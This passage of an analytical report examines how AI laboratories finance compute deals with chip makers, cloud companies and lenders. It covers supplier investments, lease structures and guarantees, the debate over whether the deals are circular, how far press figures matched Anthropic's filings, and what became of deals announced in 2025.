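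Young suppliers depend far more on a single customer than established ones do. Cape Fear Advisors found that each supplier's largest commitment from an AI laboratory was 9.9 times annual revenue at Oracle, 2,057 times at SB Energy and 3,133 times at Nscale. Oracle could lose a customer and remain a large company, but SB Energy and Nscale have little other business.

### Suppliers that pay their customers

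AMD's agreement with Anthropic is an example of a supplier investing in its own customer. Constantin (2026) reported the agreement on July 23 in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*, which confirms the month estimated in the list of deals.

1. AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic in return for shares.
2. Anthropic agrees to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's chips, for more than $20 billion.
3. AMD delivers the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and Anthropic pays for the chips.

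Anthropic's model Claude will also help develop ROCm, the software for running AI on AMD's chips. AMD stands to receive at least four times as much in sales as it invests. If Anthropic ran out of money, AMD would lose its investment and the remaining orders, but it would keep the payments for chips already delivered.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* cites a Wall Street Journal report that AMD may backstop some of the debt for data centres that would house its chips. This would increase AMD's exposure, because it would have to cover part of the loss if a borrower failed to pay.

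Investment on this scale does not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". According to Zinner, Amazon has also accepted a 12% limit on its stake and Google a 14.99% limit, though each company can waive its own limit.

In their October 2025 agreement, AMD, the chip seller, gave OpenAI, the buyer, a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price.

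1. OpenAI earns the first part of the warrant when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips.
2. It earns later parts as its purchases grow towards 6 GW, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets.
3. The last part requires a share price of $600.

At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, nearly as much as the "well over $100 billion" of revenue that AMD's chief executive forecast. OpenAI would in effect get most of its money back. The new shares would leave AMD's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but only after a large rise in the value of their shares. OpenAI would receive no shares unless it bought chips.

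### A company that exists to buy chips

An AI lab can also obtain chips without buying them or relying on the supplier's own cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail the lease that Apollo and Blackstone arranged for Anthropic, covering more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs.

1. Anthropic commits to lease the equipment for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, the company created for the deal, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
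3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the collateral.
4. The company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers what the supported lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion.

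The debt has three parts, which rank in order of repayment.

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, senior | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. If the equipment sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would get all their money back, the junior lenders would lose $2.5 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If it sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $15 billion and the junior lenders would lose everything. The senior lenders would lose money only if the sale raised less than $1 billion, or if Broadcom failed too.

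The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 lenders also get repaid first.

Several companies have more than one role in this arrangement. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* notes that Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, while Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees the debt. Apollo set up the company, buys some of its senior debt and takes the first loss. Broadcom's June accounts refer to Anthropic only as "a customer", so someone reading only those accounts could miss the connection.

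Anthropic uses a similar method for buildings. At five sites, developers including TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 have raised about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres. Fluidstack rents the buildings and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google can step in if Fluidstack stops paying, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Even with Google's support, TeraWulf and its lenders carry the risk of late construction until Fluidstack starts paying rent, which may be one reason the debt pays 7.75%.

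Anthropic can issue Broadcom a separate $42 billion of notes instead of paying chip rent in cash, with no outside lender involved. Rijo found that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years at 9%. Broadcom can record both a lease and a loan to Anthropic, but it receives no cash for that rent until Anthropic repays the notes.

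### Guarantees from a chip maker and a bank

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease of a data centre campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus. The first 0.8 GW should open in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. The 10 GW in the article's title refers to the new power infrastructure, while *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the size of the campus as 8 GW.

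Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW and works in stages:

1. OpenAI leases the buildings, which will hold Nvidia chips.
2. If OpenAI abandons the lease, SB Energy looks for another tenant.
3. If it finds none and has to sell the site, Nvidia pays the shortfall in value, up to $105 billion.

Nvidia is therefore insuring the value of the buildings rather than promising to pay OpenAI's rent, as *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) emphasises. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. In return, it gains a site for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips, by the Wall Street Journal's estimate. Earlier talks were about a guarantee of up to $250 billion, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

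The cap is less generous than its size suggests, because Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own chip sales were falling. At that point OpenAI would be in trouble and no other tenant would want 4.25 GW of data centres. Broadcom faces the same problem with its backstop for Anthropic's TPUs, because used chips would sell for the least when demand for new ones was weak.

OpenAI gave no price for the Ohio lease, so it belongs with the unpriced deals and not in the dollar count. Including it in the gigawatt figures raises the largest deal of the second half of 2026 from 2 GW to 8 GW and the median from 0.5 GW to 1.2 GW. So the largest deals have not shrunk much in gigawatts, although the typical one has. At the annual rent estimated for IREN's buildings, $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion per gigawatt, renting the first 4.25 GW for 20 years would cost $110 billion to $150 billion. The lease is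 therefore probably another OpenAI deal above $100 billion.

Some local terms are not yet final. In November, Pike County (2026) published proposed tax terms for up to 17 buildings and asked residents to comment before reaching a definitive agreement with SB Energy.

A bank can also provide a guarantee. Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* that J.P. Morgan issued a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit for Volta's six-year, $10 billion contract to supply 133 megawatts in Norway. With a standby letter of credit, the bank promises to pay the other side if the company that requested the letter breaks the agreed terms. The bank then collects the money from that company.

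It's unclear from Park's account who would receive the money. Park describes the letter as moving credit risk away from Volta, a seven-month-old startup, which suggests it protects the customer if Volta fails. But banks also issue such letters for tenants, to protect landlords and their lenders from missed rent. In either case, $1.3 billion covers 13% of the contract, or about nine months of average payments, so most of the risk stays with the two companies. The evidence is thin, and Anthropic declined to comment on reports that it was the customer.

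### Are the deals circular?

Critics call these arrangements circular because suppliers give money to customers that then spend it on the suppliers' products. Grogan makes this argument about cloud companies. A cloud company invests in a laboratory at a valuation it helps to set, and the laboratory spends the money on that company's cloud. The spending raises the cloud company's revenue, and new investors use the last valuation as the starting point for a higher one. Because the cloud company sells the computing, it gains when the laboratory spends more, whereas an ordinary investor would press the laboratory to spend less.

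Amazon's stake in Anthropic is Grogan's main example. Amazon paid $8 billion for it, and it was reportedly worth $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon calculated that value with its own models because there was no market price. Anthropic's listing in November weakens this part of the argument, since public investors now set the price.

A laboratory needs computers before it can sell what they produce, so somebody has to pay first. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI found that investors arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt financing it in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply. By May, annualised revenue was above $47 billion. Grogan had written in March that the circular structure was collapsing, but the following months provided evidence against that prediction. The rapid growth shows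 that the computers had paying customers, though it doesn't prove that every deal was sound.

This table compares how much Anthropic's suppliers have offered it with how much it has promised to buy from them. It excludes investments Amazon and Google made before 2026.

| Supplier | Investment or loans offered | Anthropic's commitment | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Up to $30 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 25% |
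| Amazon | Up to $20 billion | At least $110 billion | 18% |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | 11% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | $161 billion | 26% |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion | More than $20 billion | Up to 25% |

Even if each supplier paid in full, Anthropic would have to find about three quarters of the money elsewhere, so suppliers are not paying for most of their own sales to Anthropic. They may still be paying for enough to make demand look stronger than it would without their money.

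Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to Zinner. Google's remaining $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's terms fit the critics' description better because they reward Anthropic for adding computing capacity whether or not customers pay for it.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate a circular deal from ordinary investment ahead of revenue.

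- Where the laboratory's revenue comes from. Business customers who pay by use supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy its models, so the useful figure is the share from customers that aren't suppliers.
- Whether it needs suppliers' cash to pay its bills. Google and Amazon bought about $15 billion of Anthropic's shares in the spring, more than the roughly $9 billion it spent on computing in the whole half-year. That looks circular. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the period and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its customers were covering its costs.
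- Whether outsiders lend without a supplier's promise. Only 13% of the $34.5 billion for Google's chips came without one. A growing share, at falling interest rates, would support the reply.
- Whether buying continues when support shrinks. OpenAI signed the Ohio lease after the proposed guarantee had fallen by more than half, which is mild evidence that the guarantee wasn't its only reason to sign.

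For Anthropic, the evidence so far favours the reply, but larger bills are coming. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose about 77% in the third quarter from the previous quarter, while revenue rose about 47%, according to Sean. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, so most of the revenue needed for those bills was still uncertain.

OpenAI has filed no public accounts, so outsiders can't make the same comparisons. Unless its revenue grows quickly, OpenAI will need new capital to meet its commitments. If most of that capital comes from chip makers and cloud companies, the charge of circularity will be much stronger against OpenAI than it now is against Anthropic.

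## How close are reported figures to what the contracts say?

Anthropic's stock market filings provide a check on earlier reported prices for its deals. Until September 2026, nearly every public price for one of these deals came from a company announcement or an unnamed source. Late that month, Reuters described a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26 and filed amended versions on November 2 and November 10.

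Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) warns on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and several figures changed within weeks. A dash means that press accounts of that version omit the figure.

| Commitment ($ billion) | Draft, late September | October 26 | November 2 | November 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, minimum | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 | 121.6 |
| Amazon, minimum | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 | – |
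| Microsoft, minimum | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| Broadcom, chip leases | 161.2 | 161 | – | – |

The September figures come from a Reuters story reprinted by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The November 10 figures come from *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Having several versions helps because you can't tell from the last filing alone whether a report was wrong or the contract grew afterward.

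### Reported prices against filed ones

The next table compares the best-known earlier figure for each supplier with the figure in the November 2 filing or, for Nscale, in Nscale's prospectus. The error is the reported figure minus the filed one, divided by the filed one, so a plus sign means the report was too high.

| Supplier | Earlier figure | Filed figure | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About $200 billion over five years | At least $121.3 billion | +65% |
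| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years | At least $110.0 billion | −9% |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | At least $44.9 billion | −33% |
| Nscale | About $45 billion | Up to $44.6 billion | +1% |
| Lambda | $35 billion | $34.9 billion | +0.3% |
| Broadcom | About $36 billion, for one financing | About $161 billion | −78% |

The three large errors have different causes, and only Google's might be a plain mistake.

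Zinner cited the $200 billion figure before the filing came out, and later decided that the filing doesn't correct it, because nothing shows that the two figures cover the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google TPU capacity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031, but leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations. Adding it to the minimum gives a total of $246 billion to $271 billion. The press figure is 19% to 26% lower than that total.

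The reported figure and the filed minimum also cover different periods. The reported figure averages $40 billion a year, while Sean puts the average for the filed minimum at about $16.5 billion. If Anthropic spread its payments for the minimum and the extra TPU capacity evenly, then in the five years from April 2026 it would pay about $83 billion of the minimum and $102 billion to $122 billion for the extra capacity, or $184 billion to $204 billion in all. The $200 billion falls inside that range, so it may have been a fair estimate of expected spending that readers took for a binding promise. This is a guess, because Google is only one of the providers of the later capacity and nobody has published a payment schedule.

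Almost all of the apparent error in the Microsoft figure comes from later growth in the commitment. The companies announced $30 billion in November 2025, less than 5% below the $31.4 billion minimum in the draft. Anthropic added $13.5 billion between the draft and the October filing. If the companies signed that increase in one step, it is another deal of at least $10 billion that the list above leaves out.

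For Broadcom, the earlier figure covered only the financing that Apollo and Blackstone arranged. Augment reported roughly $36 billion, close to the $34.5 billion the lenders agreed to provide. The filed leases are worth more than four times as much, so treating the financing as the whole of Anthropic's chip leasing understates it by about $125 billion.

The $125.2 billion of rent before interest that Forlini reports probably covers the same leases as the $161 billion. Repaying $125.2 billion in five equal yearly payments at 9% interest would cost $160.9 billion in total. Rijo found that rate on Broadcom's separate notes to Anthropic, but Anthropic may pay a different rate on the leases, and the match could be a coincidence.

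The reports on Nscale and Lambda were very accurate. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total and the six-year term three weeks before Nscale published its prospectus. CNA attributed the Lambda price to one unnamed source, and *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) gave a six-year term from the same source. Both prices look like rounded contract prices, so the sources had probably seen the contracts or spoken to somebody who had.

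### Which commitments Anthropic can leave

A report can have the right price and still give a poor idea of how much money will change hands.

| Supplier | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above, and also for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
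| Broadcom | Five years | Only after a default |
| Nscale | Six years | If Nscale misses milestones or can't keep the capacity running |
| Lambda | Six years | Now, because Lambda missed a deadline |

In this comparison, the reported prices were most accurate for the two least certain contracts. Nscale has only a "best efforts" obligation to find the financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic has no present intention of cancelling the Lambda contract, according to 东方财富网. The first press reports on both deals gave a total and a term, and a reader could easily have assumed that the money was as firmly committed as Amazon's.

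The Google and Amazon deals are firmer than the announcements and reports suggest, because Anthropic must make up any shortfall with cash. According to KSL, Anthropic can't cancel, or must pay regardless of use, about 80% of the draft's total. The main exception was the SpaceX contract, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That contract has since been enlarged.

The Nscale and Lambda deals make up at most $79.5 billion of the $213.8 billion that Anthropic classed in November as conditional or open to termination. AMD's agreement, worth more than $20 billion, also depends on price and financing terms, and Volta's $10 billion may be conditional too. Even counting both, about $104 billion doesn't match any deal on the list. Some of that may be long leases for buildings and power whose developers still need permits or loans.

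A company can also end up paying more than its filed minimum. Global Data Center Hub points out that some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years and pass on fuel costs with no cap. If gas prices rose sharply, Anthropic would pay more than the table of obligations shows for the same amount of computing.

### From $517 billion to $900.9 billion

The Information's $517 billion and the $518 billion in the draft that Reuters saw three weeks later are not two confirmations of the same number.

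The draft's total covers six partners, and its parts are public:

The amounts for Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), SpaceX ($84.5 billion) and AMD ($20 billion) add up to $518.2 billion.

That sum omits Nscale and Lambda, although Parekh discusses both when describing The Information's tally. The prices that were public at the time give a rough version of the newsletter's arithmetic: $200 billion for Google, $100 billion for Amazon, $30 billion for Microsoft, $45 billion each for SpaceX and Nscale, $35 billion for Lambda, $10 billion for Volta and $6.8 billion for CoreWeave. These add up to about $472 billion, nine tenths of The Information's total. This version puts Google $89 billion higher than the draft does and leaves out Broadcom's $161 billion, and errors that large in opposite directions can produce a total that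 looks right.

Reporters working from Anthropic's public prospectus reached different totals because the company had left the overall figure blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. The larger figure is the sum of the cloud contracts, $125.2 billion of lease payments and the top of the TPU estimate. Forlini reached $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the TPU estimate to $417 billion of contracts. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed those contracts on December 31, 2025, but that date must be wrong, because Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of 2025.

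The blank was filled on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the total as about $895.4 billion, covering purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by September 30 or afterwards. The steps from the September draft to that figure are roughly these:

| Step | Amount ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
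| Six partners in the September draft | 518.2 | 518.2 |
| Enlarged SpaceX contract | 36.0 | 554.2 |
| Increase in the Microsoft minimum | 13.5 | 567.7 |
| Increase in the Google minimum | 10.2 | 577.9 |
| Nscale, Lambda, Volta and CoreWeave | 96.3 | 674.2 |
| Everything else, mostly leases for buildings and power | 221.2 | 895.4 |
| Additions by November 10 | 5.5 | 900.9 |

AIStockWire's ledger lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic, within $3 billion of the running total after the neoclouds are added. The two should be close, because the ledger leaves out data centre leases. Those leases probably make up most of the gap between the ledger and Anthropic's own total.

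The $221.2 billion in the "everything else" row is a remainder, not a filed number, but most of it can be checked. On June 30, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Subtracting the Broadcom leases leaves about $160 billion, presumably for buildings, power and other equipment. Leases and smaller contracts signed after June would have to account for the other $61 billion, which is plausible for a company that added about $245 billion of obligations in four months. If some of the Broadcom leases had already started by June, the $160 billion would be larger and the $61 billion smaller.

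The SpaceX contract is the weakest part of the calculation. The table includes it at the full $120.5 billion, but Anthropic may have counted only the fees it can't avoid. Those come to no more than about $25 billion up to May 2027, when both SpaceX agreements could have ended. In that case, the remainder would be about $95 billion larger. There is some reason to suspect this, because the $4.3 billion of conditional and terminable commitments due by the end of September 2027 is less than two months of SpaceX's full fee, so most of the SpaceX contract can't be in that group. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic doesn't put a contract in the group until its right to leave takes effect.

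Most of the last increase, to $900.9 billion, came from Microsoft, whose minimum rose by $4.3 billion. Google's rose by $0.3 billion, and everyone else accounts for less than $1 billion of the increase. All of these totals exclude the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Including it would bring the latest total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion, but Anthropic may end up taking less of that capacity or paying a different price.

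The filed total of $895.4 billion is a poor measure of computing deals because it mixes five-year chip leases with 20-year power contracts. The ledger's figure better matches the deals a forecaster would count in a base rate. The filed total is the right figure for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

### What suppliers have to disclose

Most of the evidence on OpenAI's contracts has to come from the companies that sell to it, and those companies are required to disclose less than many readers expect.

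A company listed in the United States must report its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned) and roughly when it expects to earn that revenue, but it doesn't have to split the total by customer. If one customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, it must disclose the share but can withhold the name. It must file the text of an ordinary sales contract only if its business depends substantially on that contract, and even then it can often black out the price. Selling computing capacity is ordinary business for a cloud company, so its biggest contract may never appear in its filings under the customer's name. The SEC's staff sometimes ask about such contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they asked SpaceX about its Anthropic deal one day after Elon Musk described the terms on X.

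Buyers have to disclose somewhat more than suppliers about future commitments. Anthropic's accounts include its fixed purchase commitments and the large leases it has signed that have not yet started. That is why one buyer's prospectus established more deal prices than years of suppliers' reports.

Remaining performance obligations can be far below the total value of the same contracts. For example, a customer might sign a five-year contract at $2 billion a year, or $10 billion in total, that lets it leave without penalty after three years. After the first year of service, the supplier's remaining performance obligations are only $4 billion, because it has already earned $2 billion and can't count the last two years, which the customer hasn't firmly promised to pay for. The measure also leaves out optional purchases and usage above the minimum. Rent on a building usually falls under separate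 accounting rules for leases, so a landlord with a huge signed lease may report almost no remaining performance obligations.

"Total contract value" and "backlog" have no such standard rules. Each company defines them for itself, and many include amounts at their maximum.

Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted value at the end of August 2026. Its remaining performance obligations were $56.4 billion at an earlier date. Nscale signed a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic in August, which explains all but $2.4 billion of the difference if the earlier date was before that signing, as the arithmetic suggests. Revenue that Nscale had already earned or other new contracts could easily account for the rest. Dina (2026), in *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog*, had reported $51 billion of contracted but unearned revenue on August 7. The publicly known figure doubled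 in six weeks, mostly because of the Anthropic contract.

Neither of Nscale's measures shows how likely the money is to arrive. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the $103.4 billion, as 李 reports, and nobody had committed to finance the Anthropic half. If Nscale's next accounts include the Anthropic contract in remaining performance obligations at close to full value, that will mean Nscale and its auditors regard it as an enforceable sale despite the missing finance.

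SB Energy's figure deserves the least weight. The company, which is building OpenAI's Ohio campus, has published a backlog of $439 billion, which it describes in its filing as a hypothetical estimate. The Ohio lease covers about 8 GW for 20 years. If that lease accounted for the whole backlog, OpenAI would be paying about $2.7 billion per gigawatt per year, well above the $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion estimated earlier for a building alone. The backlog isn't a price for the Ohio lease, and it may include electricity, other sites or future price increases.

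### How the $300 billion Oracle figure became public

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is the largest on the list, and no filing by either company gives its price. The reported figure became public piece by piece during 2025.

1. On June 30, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. It didn't name the customer.
2. In July, OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW of new data centre capacity, without a price.
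3. On September 9, Oracle reported that its remaining performance obligations had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter. It attributed the increase to several very large contracts, again without names.
4. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over about five years. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.
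5. On September 23, OpenAI itself valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years.

The newspaper's figure therefore rested on an anonymous report for 13 days, until OpenAI, the buyer, stated it. OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence, but it didn't describe a minimum, and OpenAI had an interest in making the programme look large.

Oracle's accounts support the reported $300 billion figure but don't confirm it. Oracle's contracted future revenue rose by $317 billion in one quarter, which is enough to include a $300 billion contract but not a $400 billion one. This upper limit is useful because Oracle has strong reasons to get its accounts right. The accounts don't set a similar lower limit, because Oracle signed contracts with other customers in the same quarter and didn't say how much each was worth.

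The total later reached $664 billion. If it still includes the whole OpenAI contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45%. But the public filings don't show the customer's name, the length of the contract, what OpenAI owes if it uses less than agreed, or whether either side can end the contract early. In the list of large deals, $300 billion is best read as the maximum that both companies expect, and the minimum is unknown. Anthropic's contracts show that a minimum can differ from the public figure in either direction. Its Google minimum is 39% below the figure in the press, while its Amazon minimum is higher than the one the companies announced.

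The rise in Oracle's total also shows how a forecaster can use a supplier's accounts when the contracts are secret. A jump of hundreds of billions of dollars in one quarter means that the supplier has signed a very large amount of new business, but it can't show which laboratory signed or whether there was one huge contract or several ordinary ones.

### How much error to allow

The cases support a rough ranking of evidence from most to least reliable. The ranges apply to the value of a signed contract, not to what the buyer will eventually pay.

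| Evidence | Cases | Suggested error range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum in the buyer's filing | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Near zero on the filing date |
| Maximum in the supplier's filing | Nscale | Near zero, though only one case supports it |
| Press report of a confidential draft | Anthropic's September draft | Near zero on the date of the draft |
| Price in a company announcement | Amazon, Microsoft | Up to 10% too low |
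| Rise in a supplier's unearned revenue | Oracle | Gives an upper limit only |
| Anonymous report on one new contract | Nscale, Lambda, the TPU financing | Within 5% either way |
| Anonymous report on a whole relationship | Google | From 25% too low to 65% too high |

Anonymous reports on a single contract rank near the bottom, even though their errors were smaller than those of the announcements, because the three cases in the table are all deals that went ahead. A false report would have had no filing to check it against. Reports of talks are riskier still. The announcements erred in a predictable direction, because companies said "more than" or rounded down, so a forecaster can correct for the error.

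The accuracy of a reported figure depends on its date more than the ranges suggest. Microsoft's minimum was accurate as of the September draft but 36% too low by November 10, only because Anthropic kept buying. A figure from any row goes out of date when the parties amend the contract, and the larger buyers seem to amend theirs every few months.

The ranges also come from only one buyer, Anthropic, and six suppliers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for most of this period, so its bankers and lawyers had unusually good documents that could leak. Reports about OpenAI or Meta may be less accurate, and public information doesn't yet allow the same test.

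These limits are still precise enough for many forecasting questions. Suppose a question asks about deals of at least $30 billion, and a newspaper reports a new contract worth $35 billion, citing one unnamed source. An error of 5% would put the true value between about $33 billion and $37 billion, still above the threshold. If the newspaper instead reported that a laboratory had promised a cloud company $45 billion across several agreements, the range from the Google case would run from about $27 billion to $60 billion. That report alone shouldn't settle the question, and a forecaster should look for a filing, or at least a company statement, that gives the value of the newest agreement.

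## What happens to deals after they are announced?

Following 13 deals from 2025 over time helps show how announced deals turn out. Eleven are the priced deals of $10 billion or more on the list above, with headline values totaling about $811 billion. The other two are OpenAI's 10 GW agreements with Nvidia and Broadcom, which had no published price for the computing.

By early December 2026, the parties had enlarged five of the 13 deals. Two were running late, and a smaller arrangement had replaced the Nvidia agreement. Public evidence doesn't show how the other five are going.

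Although the announcements and filings described above show growth, reports on construction sites point to delays. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider investigation, reports that about 140 megawatts of the capacity Nebius promised Microsoft may slip into 2027. It also mentions trouble at the Wisconsin and New Mexico sites that Oracle is building for OpenAI. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) covers the end of the Nvidia plan.

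| Buyer and supplier | Outcome by December 2026 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave | Enlarged from $11.9 billion to $22.4 billion | Fierce Network |
| Meta, Google | Unknown | Press report of the signing only |
| Microsoft, Nebius | Late, in part | ServerNews |
| OpenAI, Oracle | Late, in part | ServerNews |
| Meta, CoreWeave | Enlarged from $14 billion to $21 billion or $35 billion | CoreWeave's announcement, April 2026 |
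| OpenAI, AMD | Unknown, with the first 1 GW due by the end of December | Fierce Network |
| Meta, Oracle | Unknown | Fierce Network, on the signing only |
| Anthropic, Google | Enlarged from "tens of billions" to at least $121.6 billion | Anthropic's filing, November 10 |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | Unknown, but still in force | AIStockWire's November ledger |
| OpenAI, Amazon | Enlarged from $38 billion to $138 billion | The companies' announcement, February 2026 |
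| Anthropic, Microsoft | Enlarged from $30 billion to at least $49.2 billion | Anthropic's filing, November 10 |
| OpenAI, Nvidia | Replaced | eWeek |
| OpenAI, Broadcom | Unknown, with deliveries due to begin by the end of December | Fierce Network |

Google's row is the most debatable. Sean dates Anthropic's main hosting contract with Google to March 2026, so the companies may have added a new contract and left the October 2025 contract unchanged.

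| Outcome | Deals | Share of deals | Share of priced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged | 5 | 38% | 14% |
| Late, at least in part | 2 | 15% | 39% |
| Replaced | 1 | 8% | No price |
| Unknown | 5 | 38% | 47% |
| On time, reduced or cancelled | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The late share of the value is so high because it includes Oracle's $300 billion contract, although only some of that contract's sites are known to be late. The zero for deals on time is also misleading, because reporters write about delays and new money but give routine deliveries little coverage. OpenAI already had Nvidia systems running at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in February 2026, so some of the group's suppliers were delivering.

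It is too early to judge the final outcome of any of the 13 deals, because the contracts with published lengths run for at least five years. For three of the deals, it is too early to judge even the first delivery. AMD and Broadcom have until the end of December to start delivering, and Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft began only in November 2026.

OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft shows how long it can take to learn whether a deal will be fulfilled. By the end of 2025, two months after the announcement, Microsoft's remaining performance obligations had risen 110% from a year earlier to $625 billion, and The Fifth Person links the jump in new orders to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Microsoft expected to earn only a quarter of the $625 billion within 12 months, so it won't be clear before 2027 whether OpenAI will meet most of its commitment.

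The enlarged deals show that headline values can be too low. Excluding Google's, the four deals were worth $93.9 billion when announced and at least $230.6 billion by late 2026, about two and a half times as much. Amazon's $100 billion addition accounts for most of the increase, but the other three also grew by at least half. A forecaster who automatically cut every headline value would have done badly on these contracts. However, the added spending is also only promised, and a supplier can win more business while it is behind on the first order.

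### The letter of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt started running (NVIDIA, 2025). The first gigawatt was planned for the second half of 2026 and would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

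Ten weeks after Nvidia and OpenAI announced their $100 billion deal, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that there was still no definitive agreement, as Roytburg reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (2025). Nothing obliged OpenAI to buy the systems or Nvidia to invest. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia called the plan "the OpenAI opportunity" and warned that the companies might never sign, according to Wccftech's *Nvidia says there's no guarantee OpenAI will proceed*.

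Kress also told investors that Nvidia's forecast of about $500 billion in sales of its two newest chip generations for 2025 and 2026 did not include the new plan with OpenAI. Nvidia's shares had risen 4% on the September news of the deal, and analysts had estimated that it could bring in as much as $500 billion.

At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. Jensen Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", but he also told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment". When they asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said "it's up to OpenAI" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*).

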